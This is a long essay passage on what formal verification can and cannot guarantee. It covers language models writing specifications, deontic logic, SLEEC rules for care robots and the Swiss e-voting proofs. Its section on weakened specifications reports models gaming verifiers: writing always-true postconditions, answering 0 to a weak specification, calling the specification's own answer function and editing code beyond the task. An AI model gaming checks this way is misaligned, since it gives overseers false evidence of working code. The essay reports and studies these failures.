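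A computer acts on a model of the world, and a model must omit almost everything to be useful. But the program's actions take place in the real world, including the parts the model omits. A proof relates the program only to the model, and no formal theory relates the model to the world. Smith thought "correct" was a misleading word for what such proofs show, which is that two descriptions are consistent with each other. Even with a flawless proof that it reported an attack exactly when its model contained one, the warning system would still have raised the alarm at moonrise.

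Fetzer later made a related point about physical chips, but Smith's argument would hold even if every chip were perfect. Many people who work on verification now accept Smith's argument. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls the gap between what a specification says and what was meant one of the best-understood topics in the field, and doubts that a programming language can do much about it.

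The best reply is that an unverified warning system would have relied on the same assumptions about the sky, and its designers might never have written them down. If a specification had included the assumption "every strong echo comes from within 5,000 kilometres", an astronomer could have objected to it. A monitor can also check such an assumption while the system runs. A radar echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return from the moon, compared with 0.03 seconds from 5,000 kilometres away, so a monitor able to measure the longer delay could have reported that the model no longer fitted.

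This works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed and written down. The people at Thule had an advantage because they could take into account where Khrushchev was, which no sensible engineer would have included in a model of radar echoes.

### How faithfully language models write specifications

Language models increasingly write the specification as well as the proof. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software projects, five times each. The models did worst on a requirement that allowed a manual override except during two special conditions, with only 17% of answers correct. A typical wrong answer meant "if neither condition holds, then the override is allowed". A system that also allowed the override when one of the conditions held would satisfy that formula.

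Laws contain many rules of this kind. The same mistake would turn "the office may suspend a payment only if it has given notice" into "if the office has given notice, it may suspend the payment", which does not forbid suspending a payment without notice.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a program, and asked for a specification to check the program against. In 903 cases the program was wrong, and the models weren't told. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but 185 of 1,730 well-formed specifications let it pass. According to the researchers' automatic classification, 111 of these had copied the program's mistake. An office that derived its notice rule from its existing software would also risk copying the software's mistakes.

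| Study | Requirements | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 from real projects | people judge the first formula correct | 63–83%, depending on the model |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 contest problems | the specification gives the right verdict on every example | 78% for the best model, 51–58% for other leading models, 22–26% for open ones |
| Wang, Jiang and colleagues | 762 small programming tasks | an accepted specification passes checks for triviality, examples and a match with a reference | 42% |
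| Wang, Chen and colleagues | contest problems with 903 wrong programs | the specification is faithful and exposes the mistake | 24–26%, depending on the model |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked. The 42% is probably too low, because more than half of the failed specifications were flagged only by an unsuccessful attempt to prove that they matched the reference. Wang, Chen and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may also have lowered their figures. Models have also improved quickly. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly.

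Using a language model to judge the specifications is only a partial check. When Agarwal and colleagues tried this, the model missed 26% of the failures that their examples had caught.

Another approach is to formalise the same text twice and compare the results. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) did this with the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, which, like benefits rules, decide who qualifies. One copy of a small model wrote a specification, a second copy wrote a program from the same text, and a verifier checked whether the two matched. They matched in 59% of the documents that could be compared and contradicted each other outright in 26%. Some of the disagreement arose because Maji told one copy to keep to the literal wording and the other to infer what the doctors intended.

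Each disagreement points to a passage that a person should read. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both copies may misread the text in the same way. In a test with a different pair of models, one program matched the specification only because it called the specification to get its answer.

### Specifications weakened so that a proof succeeds

A model that can't find a required proof can make the task easier instead. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that a model that also writes the specification can get a proof of whatever it chose to state. *SpecRL* (2026) notes that, during training, a postcondition that is always true can receive a higher reward than a serious attempt whose proof fails. The researchers therefore gave no reward for always-true postconditions. Models sometimes change the program too. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model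 altered a starting value in the code when it should only have added notes for the verifier.

Fixing the specification before the model starts, and rejecting any answer that changes it, helps only if the specification is good. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model to write verified programs and rewarded it mainly when the verifier accepted them. The average reward on tasks outside the training set rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1. Tan then read some of the programs. One task was about packing cowbells, but its specification only required a non-negative answer, and the model had learned to answer 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function.

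Tan read the outputs for only five tasks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from such tricks. After he removed tasks with weak or revealing specifications, a new training run peaked at only 0.247, but the remaining tasks were also harder.

### Why an optimising system finds the gaps

Researchers call this behaviour *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining the reward without accomplishing the intended task, and notes that others have observed it in leading models. Trial and error is enough to produce it, without any wish to cheat, as long as the trick earns more reward than doing the intended task.

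An ordinary programmer at the benefits office knows what the notice is for. Many different programs satisfy the formula, and she will probably write one that also serves the purpose, without even considering the strange ones. An optimising system compares programs only by their score, so a loophole that saves a day is an improvement. Suppose the office trains a system to suspend payments as soon as possible after deciding to recover a debt, with the notice rule as a constraint:

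| Strategy | Shortest wait after the decision | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend without any notice | 0 days | blocked | blocked |
| Give notice about one debt, then suspend because of another | 0 days | allowed | blocked |
| Warn about every debt when recording it, long before any decision | 0 days | allowed | allowed |
| Decide, warn the claimant, then wait | 14 days | allowed | allowed |

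The last strategy is the one the office had in mind, and the system will choose it only when every faster one is blocked. After each repair, the system moves to the best strategy still allowed, which is often very similar to the one the office just forbade. AI safety researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Proving that the system obeys the repaired rule doesn't help, because the third strategy obeys it too.

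More capable systems can search more widely for such strategies. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so the checks have to improve with them. In *Multi-step SWE*, for example, one task is to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that ignored every error could run all the ordinary test programs to the end, so the tests include programs that must stop with an error.

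The office could remove much of the pressure by no longer rewarding speed. Before adopting a rule, it could also have the optimiser search a simulation for the fastest suspensions the rule allows, then show these to claimants. The search would probably find the trick with early warnings quickly, but it would not reveal the problem with hospital stays unless somebody had thought to include illness in the simulation.

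## How are duties, permissions and rights written as formal rules?

Once the office suspends a payment without notice, it has permanently broken the notice rule, and the formula doesn't cover what the office should do next. Laws and moral codes contain many instructions for what to do after something has gone wrong. They also contain permissions, and rights that one person holds against another. Philosophers have developed special logics for all of these, and engineers have tried simpler rules that a robot can follow.

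### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

*Deontic logic* adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. In the best-known version, standard deontic logic, O φ means "it ought to be that φ". O φ is true if φ holds in all *ideal worlds*, in which everyone does what they should. φ is forbidden (O ¬φ) if it holds in no ideal world, and permitted (¬O ¬φ) if it holds in at least one.

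Suppose an office ought to answer every letter. The formula "O answer", which states this duty, can be true even if the office never answers one, because the actual world need not be ideal. A temporal formula stating that the office answers every letter would be false in that case.

Two principles of this logic matter here. The first is that if φ ought to be, and it ought to be that φ leads to ψ, then ψ ought to be. If φ holds in every ideal world, and "if φ, then ψ" does too, then so does ψ. The second is known as axiom D:

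¬(O φ ∧ O ¬φ)

This means that obligations never conflict. In terms of worlds, it assumes that at least one ideal world exists, since φ and its opposite cannot both be true in the same world.

### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found four ordinary sentences that this logic can't handle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains the problem with a broken promise, but a data breach works just as well. Suppose the benefits office stores its files with an outside firm:

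1. The firm ought not to disclose a file: O ¬disclose
2. It ought to be that if the firm doesn't disclose a file, it sends no breach notice: O (¬disclose → ¬notify)
3. If the firm discloses a file, it ought to send a breach notice: disclose → O notify
4. The firm discloses a file: disclose

All four can obviously be true together. The third is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies only when somebody has broken another duty.

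In every ideal world the firm discloses nothing (sentence 1), and if it discloses nothing it sends no notice (sentence 2). So it sends no notice in any ideal world, which gives O ¬notify. But the firm has disclosed a file (sentence 4), so it ought to send a notice (sentence 3), which gives O notify. These two obligations together contradict axiom D. A verifier that took the four formulas as assumptions could then prove any statement, including false ones.

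Rewriting sentence 3 as O (disclose → notify) removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from sentence 1 alone. In every ideal world the firm discloses nothing, so "if it discloses a file, it sends a notice" is automatically true there, as is "if it discloses a file, it sells all the others". If we instead rewrite sentence 2 as ¬disclose → O ¬notify, it follows from sentence 4, which makes its condition false. In both cases, a sentence that seemed to add something becomes redundant.

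Giving up axiom D doesn't help much either. The logic still implies that the firm both ought and ought not to send a notice. This can hold only if there are no ideal worlds, and then everything is obligatory, because every statement is trivially true in all ideal worlds when there are none. The logic also implies O (¬disclose ∧ notify), which means that the firm ought to keep the file secret and send a notice about having disclosed it. Philosophers call this the *pragmatic oddity*.

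### Conditional and defeasible logics

A popular solution is to rank the possible worlds from best to worst instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal ones:

| Rank | Does the firm disclose a file? | Does it send a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes, a false alarm |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 (worst) | yes | no |

A conditional obligation O(ψ | φ) then means that ψ holds in the best of the worlds where φ holds. All four sentences fit this ranking. The firm discloses nothing in the best world overall. It sends no notice in the best world without a disclosure, and it sends one in the best world with a disclosure.

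In this logic, however, "given a disclosure, the firm ought to send a notice" and "there has been a disclosure" no longer imply that the firm ought to send a notice. If they did, the contradiction would return, since the best world overall contains no notice. But the firm's lawyers need this conclusion, so the logic needs a further rule about which facts allow them to draw it.

One suggestion is that a fact should affect what the firm must do only once nobody can change that fact. This works well for a leak that has already happened, but less well if the firm has merely decided to sell the files tomorrow. In Carmo and Jones's system, which distinguishes actual from ideal obligations, that decision is enough to change the firm's actual obligation from keeping the files secret to sending a notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it too easy to escape a duty,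 because the firm can still change its mind.

Waiting until a fact is in the past also fails when the violation and the remedy happen at the same time. For example, a website ought not to track its visitors, but if it does, it ought to display a warning while tracking them. The site could stop tracking at any moment, yet the duty to display the warning already applies.

*Defeasible* logics let a conclusion lapse when new information arrives. In Bonevac's version, sentences 1 and 2 support the conclusion that the firm ought not to send a notice. Adding sentences 3 and 4 removes that conclusion and supports the opposite one. But the logic wrongly treats the old obligation as overridden, as though the firm had a good excuse. A firm that hands over a file under a court order has an exception to its duty, while a firm that leaks a file has broken its duty. Both may have to write to the person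 concerned, but only the firm that leaked the file should pay compensation.

For a data breach, I would use the ranking and the rule about unchangeable facts. By the time a notice is due, the disclosure has already happened, so the harder cases don't arise.

### Hohfeld's four kinds of right

So far the formulas describe what ought to happen, but not who owes it to whom. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the single word "right" for several different relations. Each of his four relations gives the other party a matching position:

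| Maria has | The office has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | The office must give Maria notice before it suspends her payment. |
| a liberty | no claim | Maria may tell a newspaper about her case, and the office can't demand that she keep quiet. |
| a power | a liability | Maria can appoint her daughter to act for her, and the office must then deal with the daughter. |
| an immunity | a disability | The office can't shorten the period for appeals that the law gives Maria. |

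Claims and liberties concern what people must or may do, while powers and immunities concern who can change those duties. A specification that covers only claims and liberties could describe how the office must treat Maria's daughter but not how she came to represent Maria.

### Kanger's translation

From the 1950s, the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger translated such relations into logic with two expressions, "it shall be that" and "sees to it that". The second is needed because O φ doesn't specify who should act. For example, "It ought to be that Maria is informed" leaves open whether the office, the post room or her daughter should inform her.

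Let S be a state of affairs, for example that Maria sees her own file. Kanger's four basic types are:

| Type | Translation |
|---|---|
| Claim | It shall be that the office sees to it that S. |
| Liberty | It is not the case that it shall be that Maria sees to it that not S. |
| Power | It is not the case that it shall be that Maria does not see to it that S. |
| Immunity | It shall be that the office does not see to it that not S. |

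"Maria has a right to see her file" could describe a liberty, an immunity or a claim. As a liberty, it means only that she has no duty to avoid seeing the file. As an immunity, it means that the office must not stop her. As a claim, it means that the office must make sure she sees it. If the office puts the file on a website and lets her log in, it respects the liberty and the immunity, but it still violates the claim if she has no computer.

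The claim and the immunity differ only in their use of "not". The claim, "shall see to it that S", is the pattern of a right to be given something, and the immunity, "shall not see to it that not S", is the pattern of a negative right. Kanger combined the basic types to derive 26 possible relations between two parties regarding a single state of affairs.

His translation of "power" is the weakest part, because it describes a permission, and Hohfeld meant a legal ability. Suppose a manager tells a clerk not to approve any more payment suspensions today, and the clerk approves one anyway. The suspension may well be legally valid, in which case the clerk had the power to suspend the payment but not the permission. In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed writing powers with a separate operator, meaning that one act *counts as* another within an institution. The clerk's signature counts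 as a suspension whether or not he should have signed. Software needs the same distinction, because a password may let people do things they aren't allowed to do.

### A care robot's rule, from prose to logic

Most nurses and lawyers would struggle to write or check formulas like these. In 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed *SLEEC rules* (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural), a simpler kind of rule for robots and other autonomous systems. A typical one has the form "when this happens, do that within a certain time, unless …".

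One example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) concerns a robot in a nursing home. When the user tells it to open the curtains, it should open them unless the user is undressed. In that case it should leave them closed and tell the user why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should still open them. The paper translates these rules into ordinary logic in a few steps.

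First, they remove ambiguities such as "tells", which means "asks" when the user is speaking and "says to" when the robot is. Next, they give each piece of information its own variable. Three variables describe what the robot senses (*asks*, *dressed* and *distressed*), and three describe what it is obliged to do (*open*, *keepShut* and *explain*).

They then have to decide what "unless" means. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she won't attend if she is in Rome. But the speaker could add "and if she is in Rome, she may join online" without contradicting herself. So "φ unless ψ" means only that φ holds if ψ doesn't. The words "in which case χ" add that χ holds if ψ does. Applying this to both exceptions gives

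(asks ∧ dressed → open)
∧ (asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keepShut ∧ explain)
∧ (asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open)

The robot can now pass its observations and this formula to a standard solver. If a calm, undressed user asks, the solver derives *keepShut* and *explain* but not *open*.

Working out whether an obligation follows from a large set of such rules can be very slow in the worst case. Troquard and colleagues prove that the task is as hard as showing that a logical puzzle of the kind used earlier for neural networks has no solution. Published rule sets are small enough that this slowness hardly matters.

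The formula contains no deontic operator, so the solver treats *open* and *keepShut* as unrelated variables. If another rule required open curtains for medical reasons, the solver could derive both without detecting a contradiction. An engineer has to add ¬(open ∧ keepShut), which is axiom D for this one action.

The SLEEC form also avoids Chisholm's contradiction. It would combine the second and third sentences about the data breach into a single rule: "send no notice, unless you have disclosed a file, in which case send one". Only one half applies at a time. But the rule treats disclosure, like being undressed, as a circumstance that calls for a different response. Recording that the firm did something wrong requires a separate rule against disclosure and a check that reports when the firm has broken it.

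### What counts as undressed or distressed

The formula relies on the robot's sensors to detect when someone is "highly distressed". Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, argue that true and false are not enough to represent such terms. They replace "unless" with "if … then … else", which gives the same results for the curtain rule, and allow truth values between 0 and 1.

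In one example, a robot's user gives each type of clothing a score, such as 0.5 for trousers, 0.4 for a T-shirt and 0.1 for socks. The user counts as dressed when the scores add up to at least 0.8, so trousers and a T-shirt are enough but trousers and socks are not. The robot estimates distress from the user's age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. For a 40-year-old, heart rates from 90 to 153 count as medium and only those above 180 count as high.

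Letting users set the clothing scores is sensible, because people differ in how much they want to wear when the curtains are open. The distress scale is more doubtful, because a person can be terrified with a heart rate of 120, and a nurse would judge by their face and voice. Degrees make it easier to compute with a vague word, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff.

### Two meanings of "unless"

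The order of the exceptions matters too, as a rule for a different robot shows. In De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, a robot guides patients with diabetes through physical exercises. When a patient isn't exercising, it waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
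- If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they would like to continue.
- If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Under the translation above, each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. A patient who has done every repetition but now has a painful knee doesn't meet the first condition, so the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and say that the robot's other software should deal with severe problems. Still, many people reading the rule in English would expect the third exception to cover the knee.

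Another version of the rule language might well cover this case. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), the outermost exception decides, apparently even if the earlier ones don't apply. Two robots using different versions could therefore follow the same sentence correctly and treat the patient differently. Anyone who approves such rules should see a few worked cases as well as the English text.

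### Checking a set of rules

Calinescu and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Slightly simplified, two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call for help within 2 minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call for help within 4 minutes, unless the person doesn't agree, in which case don't call for 4 minutes.

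The two rules can conflict, although each sounds reasonable. If the person falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the first rule requires a call by 12:03 and the second forbids one until 12:04.

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a tool that looks for this and four other kinds of problem:

- A *situational conflict* arises in some circumstances in which a rule applies, as with the fall and the smoke alarm.
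- A *vacuous conflict* arises whenever a rule applies, for example if another rule always forbids what it requires.
- A rule is *redundant* if removing it wouldn't allow any new behaviour. A rule to call for help within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm would add nothing to the first rule.
- The rules are *over-restrictive* if they make some desired behaviour impossible.
- The rules are *insufficient* if a system can obey them all and still do something that people have listed as undesirable.

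The rule about falls is too restrictive as well as conflicting. An unconscious person can't agree, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when somebody has passed out on the floor. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't agree. To follow it, the robot needs a new ability to ask whether the person is all right and recognise when there is no answer.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest removing the conflict with the smoke alarm by shortening the ban on calling from 4 minutes to 1. But someone who clearly refuses help would then be protected from an unwanted call for only a minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have removed the conflict and otherwise kept the full 4 minutes. Either repair would pass a checker, although the two give different weight to the person's wishes.

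A third rule, about meals, is an example of insufficiency. The robot must announce a meal within 10 minutes unless the person is busy, in which case it reminds them later, with no limit on how much later. If somebody lists "the person misses dinner because nobody told them" as a concern, the tool can find a run in which the robot obeys the rule and this still happens. The tool can't identify concerns that nobody has listed.

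There are two main ways to check the rules. One toolkit translates them into a language for processes that interact over time and uses a model checker to compare them in pairs. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set into logic and passes it to a solver. Checking the whole set can reveal problems that don't appear in any pair. For example, if one rule requires a two-armed robot to hold a door, another to hold a tray and a third to hold a patient's hand, the robot can obey any two of the rules at once but not all three.

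### Experiments with the people who write the rules

In a first study of LEGOS-SLEEC, eight people wrote 233 rules for several systems. Two were engineers, and the other six came from law, medicine, psychology, philosophy, ethics and safety analysis. The tool found 40 problems in their rules. The participants found its reports hard to use because the reports listed every sensor value at every moment, whether or not it mattered.

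Kolyakov and colleagues then shortened the reports, and four people compared the old and new versions. For conflicts, the new version left out more than 80% of the sensor values. All four solved conflicts and insufficiencies faster with it. However, each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new one also completed words automatically, so it is hard to tell how much the shorter reports helped. For insufficiencies, the tool listed rules that might need changing. The list was useful when it had three rules, but with nine it was little better than reading all the rules.

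In Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, a language model explained each conflict in plain English and suggested repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to remove four problems that the researchers had planted in a set of rules:

| System | With the language model | Without it |
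|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | 4 of 4 in 12.5 minutes | 2 of 4 when time ran out |
| Forest-monitoring drone | 4 of 4 in 25 minutes | 2 of 4 when time ran out |

Each group first used the language model on one system, then worked without it on the other. The difference is encouraging because practice should have helped them in the second round, though they may also have been tired by then. The study measured whether the checker still found a conflict, and people can pass that test quickly by deleting one of the two rules. It did not measure whether the repaired rules were better for patients.

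Designers can choose a good repair more easily if they know why each rule exists. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) therefore record the laws and values behind a requirement before software turns it into SLEEC rules. They tried this with wearable sensors that monitor patients' health. The tool found that when a patient withdrew consent to full monitoring while the system was tracking them outdoors, one rule required the tracking to continue and another required it to stop. The records showed the designers that one rule came from the goal of monitoring the patient's health and the other from respect for their consent.

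### From rules to a working robot

After making the rules consistent, engineers must show that the robot follows them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the home-care robot finishes its current task before responding to an emergency. A model checker found a run in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for dinner. The robot takes five minutes to call for help, one minute longer than the rule allows. The engineers can then correct the design before anyone builds it.

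The alternative is to enforce the rules while the robot runs. De Sanctis and colleagues built a monitor for their exercise robot that evaluates nine SLEEC rules and can override the robot's plans. Unlike a monitor that only blocks actions, it also orders new ones, such as alerting a nurse. An invariant guards against incompatible orders, such as opening and closing the same door.

The researchers generated 750 random situations and worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each. The monitor gave the expected order every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104. The time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of their total number of clauses. The largest published rule set the researchers found has 39 rules for a car, and evaluating a set of about that size took about 15 milliseconds.

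This shows that the monitor is fast and follows the rules as written. The simulation supplied facts such as "the patient has physical problems" directly, so the tests didn't cover the much harder task of detecting them. The expected answers also came from the rules, so if the robot shows another exercise to the patient with the painful knee, that counts as correct.

De Sanctis and colleagues asked four experts whether the rules were complete and appropriate, and revised them in response. All four were researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, and none took part as a patient or nurse. The monitor treats a state as "ethics-respectful" when no rule requires anything, which assumes the rules cover everything that matters. The researchers acknowledge an incomplete set could leave the robot behaving unacceptably with no rule to correct it. They also ran one rule on a real humanoid robot, but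 that prototype doesn't yet enforce time limits.

### Proving that an agent makes the choice its principles require

A SLEEC rule handles an exception only if somebody has foreseen it. *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster, 2016) studies what an agent should do when every available plan violates some principle. The agent chooses between plans for a larger system, such as an unmanned aircraft, and ordinary control software carries them out. Each plan comes with a list of the principles it would violate, and the agent has a ranking of how serious the violations are. If no plan is acceptable, it chooses the one with the least serious violations.

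Suppose the engine of an unmanned aircraft fails and it can reach three places:

| Landing place | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| A busy road | Don't endanger people |
| A row of greenhouses | Don't damage property |
| A closed military airfield | Obey airspace rules |

If the ranking puts people first, property second and airspace rules third, the agent lands at the airfield. If the airfield is out of reach, it chooses the greenhouses. This resembles the ranking of worlds that resolved Chisholm's paradox, because the agent chooses the best option that is still possible. With a ranking, nobody has to write a separate "unless" for every combination of landing places.

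Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to prove that their agent always chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. They could prove this because the part of the agent that chooses is a program with explicit beliefs and plans. The proof would have been harder if a trained network had made the choice.

The proof depends on the agent's beliefs, and the agent may believe that a road is empty when it isn't. The lists of violated principles can also be wrong, for instance if nobody has noted that people camp at the airfield. Nor does the proof check the ranking of the principles. If an engineer reversed the order, the agent would land on the busy road to obey the airspace rules, and the model checker would still prove that it had made the most ethical choice.

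Few people would approve of ranking damage to property above danger to people, but the opposite ranking, which seems sensible, also has awkward consequences. If any danger to people outranks any damage to property, the agent must destroy every greenhouse in the valley to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone on the road.

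## Which properties tied to particular rights have been verified?

People have written formulas for only parts of three rights (secret elections, privacy and freedom from discrimination) and proved that real systems or algorithms satisfy the formulas.

### Secret and verifiable votes in Switzerland

The Swiss constitution protects citizens' free expression of their will, and federal law requires votes to be secret. Cantons have run trials of internet voting since 2004. The Federal Chancellery's (2022) ordinance for these trials requires *complete verifiability*, which means that any manipulation that falsifies the result must be detectable without giving up secrecy. Each voter must be able to check that the system registered her vote as she entered it. Auditors must be able to check that the result includes all the registered votes and no others. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Partial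 revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), mathematical proofs must also show that the voting protocol meets these requirements.

Voters can check their votes using codes sent by post. Before a referendum, the canton sends Maria a sheet with a secret code for each answer, for example 372 for yes, 815 for no and 049 for blank. She votes yes on her laptop, which encrypts and sends the vote. The servers compute the matching code without her vote being revealed to them, and the laptop displays it. If malware has changed her vote to no, the servers return 815. To hide the change, the malware would have to display 372, but it has no access to that code. Each code must have at least 1,000 possible values, so a blind guess has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the code is right, Maria confirms her vote with another secret from the sheet.

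The proof must show that whenever a voter sees the right codes and confirms, an honest part of the system has registered the vote she entered. This safety property must hold even if an attacker controls her laptop, the network and three of the four servers known as *control components*.

The Federal Chancellery's draft of the ordinance (2021) defined secrecy as a situation in which nobody holds the votes, the voters' identities and the data that link them. The usual formal definition is stricter, because an attacker might infer a vote without holding any such data. It compares two runs of the system, which makes secrecy a hyperproperty. In the first run, Maria votes yes and Omar votes no; in the second, they swap. The attacker must be unable to tell which run took place. The definition swaps two votes because changing only one would alter the published total.

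### The flaws of 2019

In 2018 Swiss Post proposed a new version of its electronic voting system, sVote, for use by entire electorates. The Spanish company Scytl had developed it and written a security proof. Swiss rules also required the source code to be public, and outside researchers began to read it. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes several ways to manipulate votes and still pass verification.

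The most serious flaw was in the shuffling of the votes. Before anyone decrypts the votes, several servers in turn shuffle and re-encrypt them, so that nobody can trace a vote back to a voter. A dishonest server could replace some votes while shuffling, so each has to supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, a set of numbers which shows that it shuffled honestly without revealing the new order. (This is evidence about one election, whereas Scytl's security proof was a mathematical argument about the protocol.)

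The evidence relies on *commitments*, which resemble sealed envelopes. To commit to a number a, the server picks a random number r and publishes

H^r × G^a

where H and G are fixed public numbers and the arithmetic wraps round at a very large prime. Later the server reveals a and r, and anyone can check that they match. This binds the server to its choice only if it doesn't know a number e with G = H^e. Suppose that it does know one, and e is 3. It commits to a = 5 with r = 2, which gives H^2 × H^15 = H^17. It can later claim to have committed to a = 4 with r = 5, because H^5 × H^12 is also H^17.

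In the sVote code, each server generated its own public numbers by picking secret exponents and raising a known base to them. An honest server would delete the exponents, but a dishonest one could keep them and use them to produce a valid-looking proof of a false shuffle. No audit of the results could have detected this. In one version, the cheating server also had to know the random numbers that voters' computers had used for encryption. Another version didn't require those numbers, but it worked only for some candidates, and only if somebody had chosen the election's parameters maliciously.

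Another flaw was in how the random challenges for these proofs were computed. In an interactive proof, the prover first states its claim, and the checker then picks a challenge at random. Without a live checker, the prover computes the challenge by applying a hash function to the claim. The sVote code left part of the claim out of the hash, so a cheating prover could compute the challenge first and then choose the missing part to fit. Malware on a voter's laptop could submit a nonsense vote and still obtain the right codes, so the voter would be satisfied, but the system would later discard her vote as invalid. A cheating server could use the same mistake to turn chosen votes into nonsense when decrypting them. The invalid votes would probably have looked suspicious, since the system was supposed to make them impossible, but the formal verification would have succeeded.

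Haines and colleagues had no reason to believe that Scytl's security proof contained an error. The proof assumed that the shuffle was sound, based on an informal reading of the academic paper that introduced the method. That paper's own proof assumed that nobody knew e. For decryption, the proof document described a check that seems correct, but the specification and the code contained a different one.

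Swissinfo reported that the Federal Chancellery and Swiss Post announced the "critical errors" in spring 2019 and withdrew the system from the 19 May vote. They had no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes. One of the weaknesses was also in the previous version, which four cantons had used in binding votes, and another affected a system in the Australian state of New South Wales. The Federal Chancellery later conceded that earlier evaluations and certifications had missed significant flaws that independent experts found once the source code was public. It now commissions the examinations itself and requires rewards for outsiders who report problems.

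### The Swiss system today

Trials resumed in 2023 with a revised system. They may include at most 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the national electorate. Swiss citizens abroad and some people with disabilities don't count towards these limits. The Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting* lists six participating cantons: Lucerne, Basel-Stadt, St Gallen, Graubünden, Thurgau and Neuchâtel.

Two kinds of proof support the revised system. *Symbolic* proofs assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and a tool called ProVerif searches for attacks on the way the participants use encryption. *Computational* proofs are arguments that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A symbolic proof based on the assumption that the commitments were sound would have missed the 2019 flaw in the shuffle.

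*Review of Symbolic Proofs for Swiss Post's Voting System* (Basin, 2021) confirmed that ProVerif could prove vote privacy and both kinds of verifiability for a suitable abstraction of the protocol. *Review of the Symbolic Models V1.4 of the Swiss Post Voting System* (Radomirović, Boureanu and Schneider, 2025) reports that all the current files still produce the expected results. The models don't cover the set-up phase, in which the canton generates codes and keys, and assume that these are in place.

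Radomirović and colleagues also report that the individual-verifiability models compute whether a ballot's zero-knowledge proof is valid but don't use the result, which they call a minor issue. If they are right, the models accept every ballot that the real system accepts and some that it would reject, so a safety property proved for the models still holds for a system that checks properly. But the theorem would also hold for a system that never checked these proofs. Since faulty proofs of this kind allowed malware to cheat in 2019, somebody should find out why the theorem doesn't seem to depend on checking them.

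The computational proof is in a weaker state. Haines and Pereira (2026), in *Final Report on Releases 1.5.0, 1.5.1, and 1.5.2*, found no progress on a required update, although they consider it sensible to wait for a planned redesign of the protocol. They also describe a weakness in individual verifiability that the proof does not cover, though the count would reveal an attack that exploited it. They think the code quality keeps improving, but they could not check all of the latest changes, which ran to more than 100,000 lines.

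Swiss Post also invites hackers to attack a copy of the system. In the 2026 test it confirmed six of 85 reported problems, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). The worst could have taken the voting server offline but did not endanger the votes.

Cortier, Debant and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for Swiss Post, propose a candidate for the next protocol. They formally prove its privacy and verifiability, allowing for the possibility that an attacker guesses a short code, and find that significantly changing the result remains exponentially hard.

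### What the voting properties leave out

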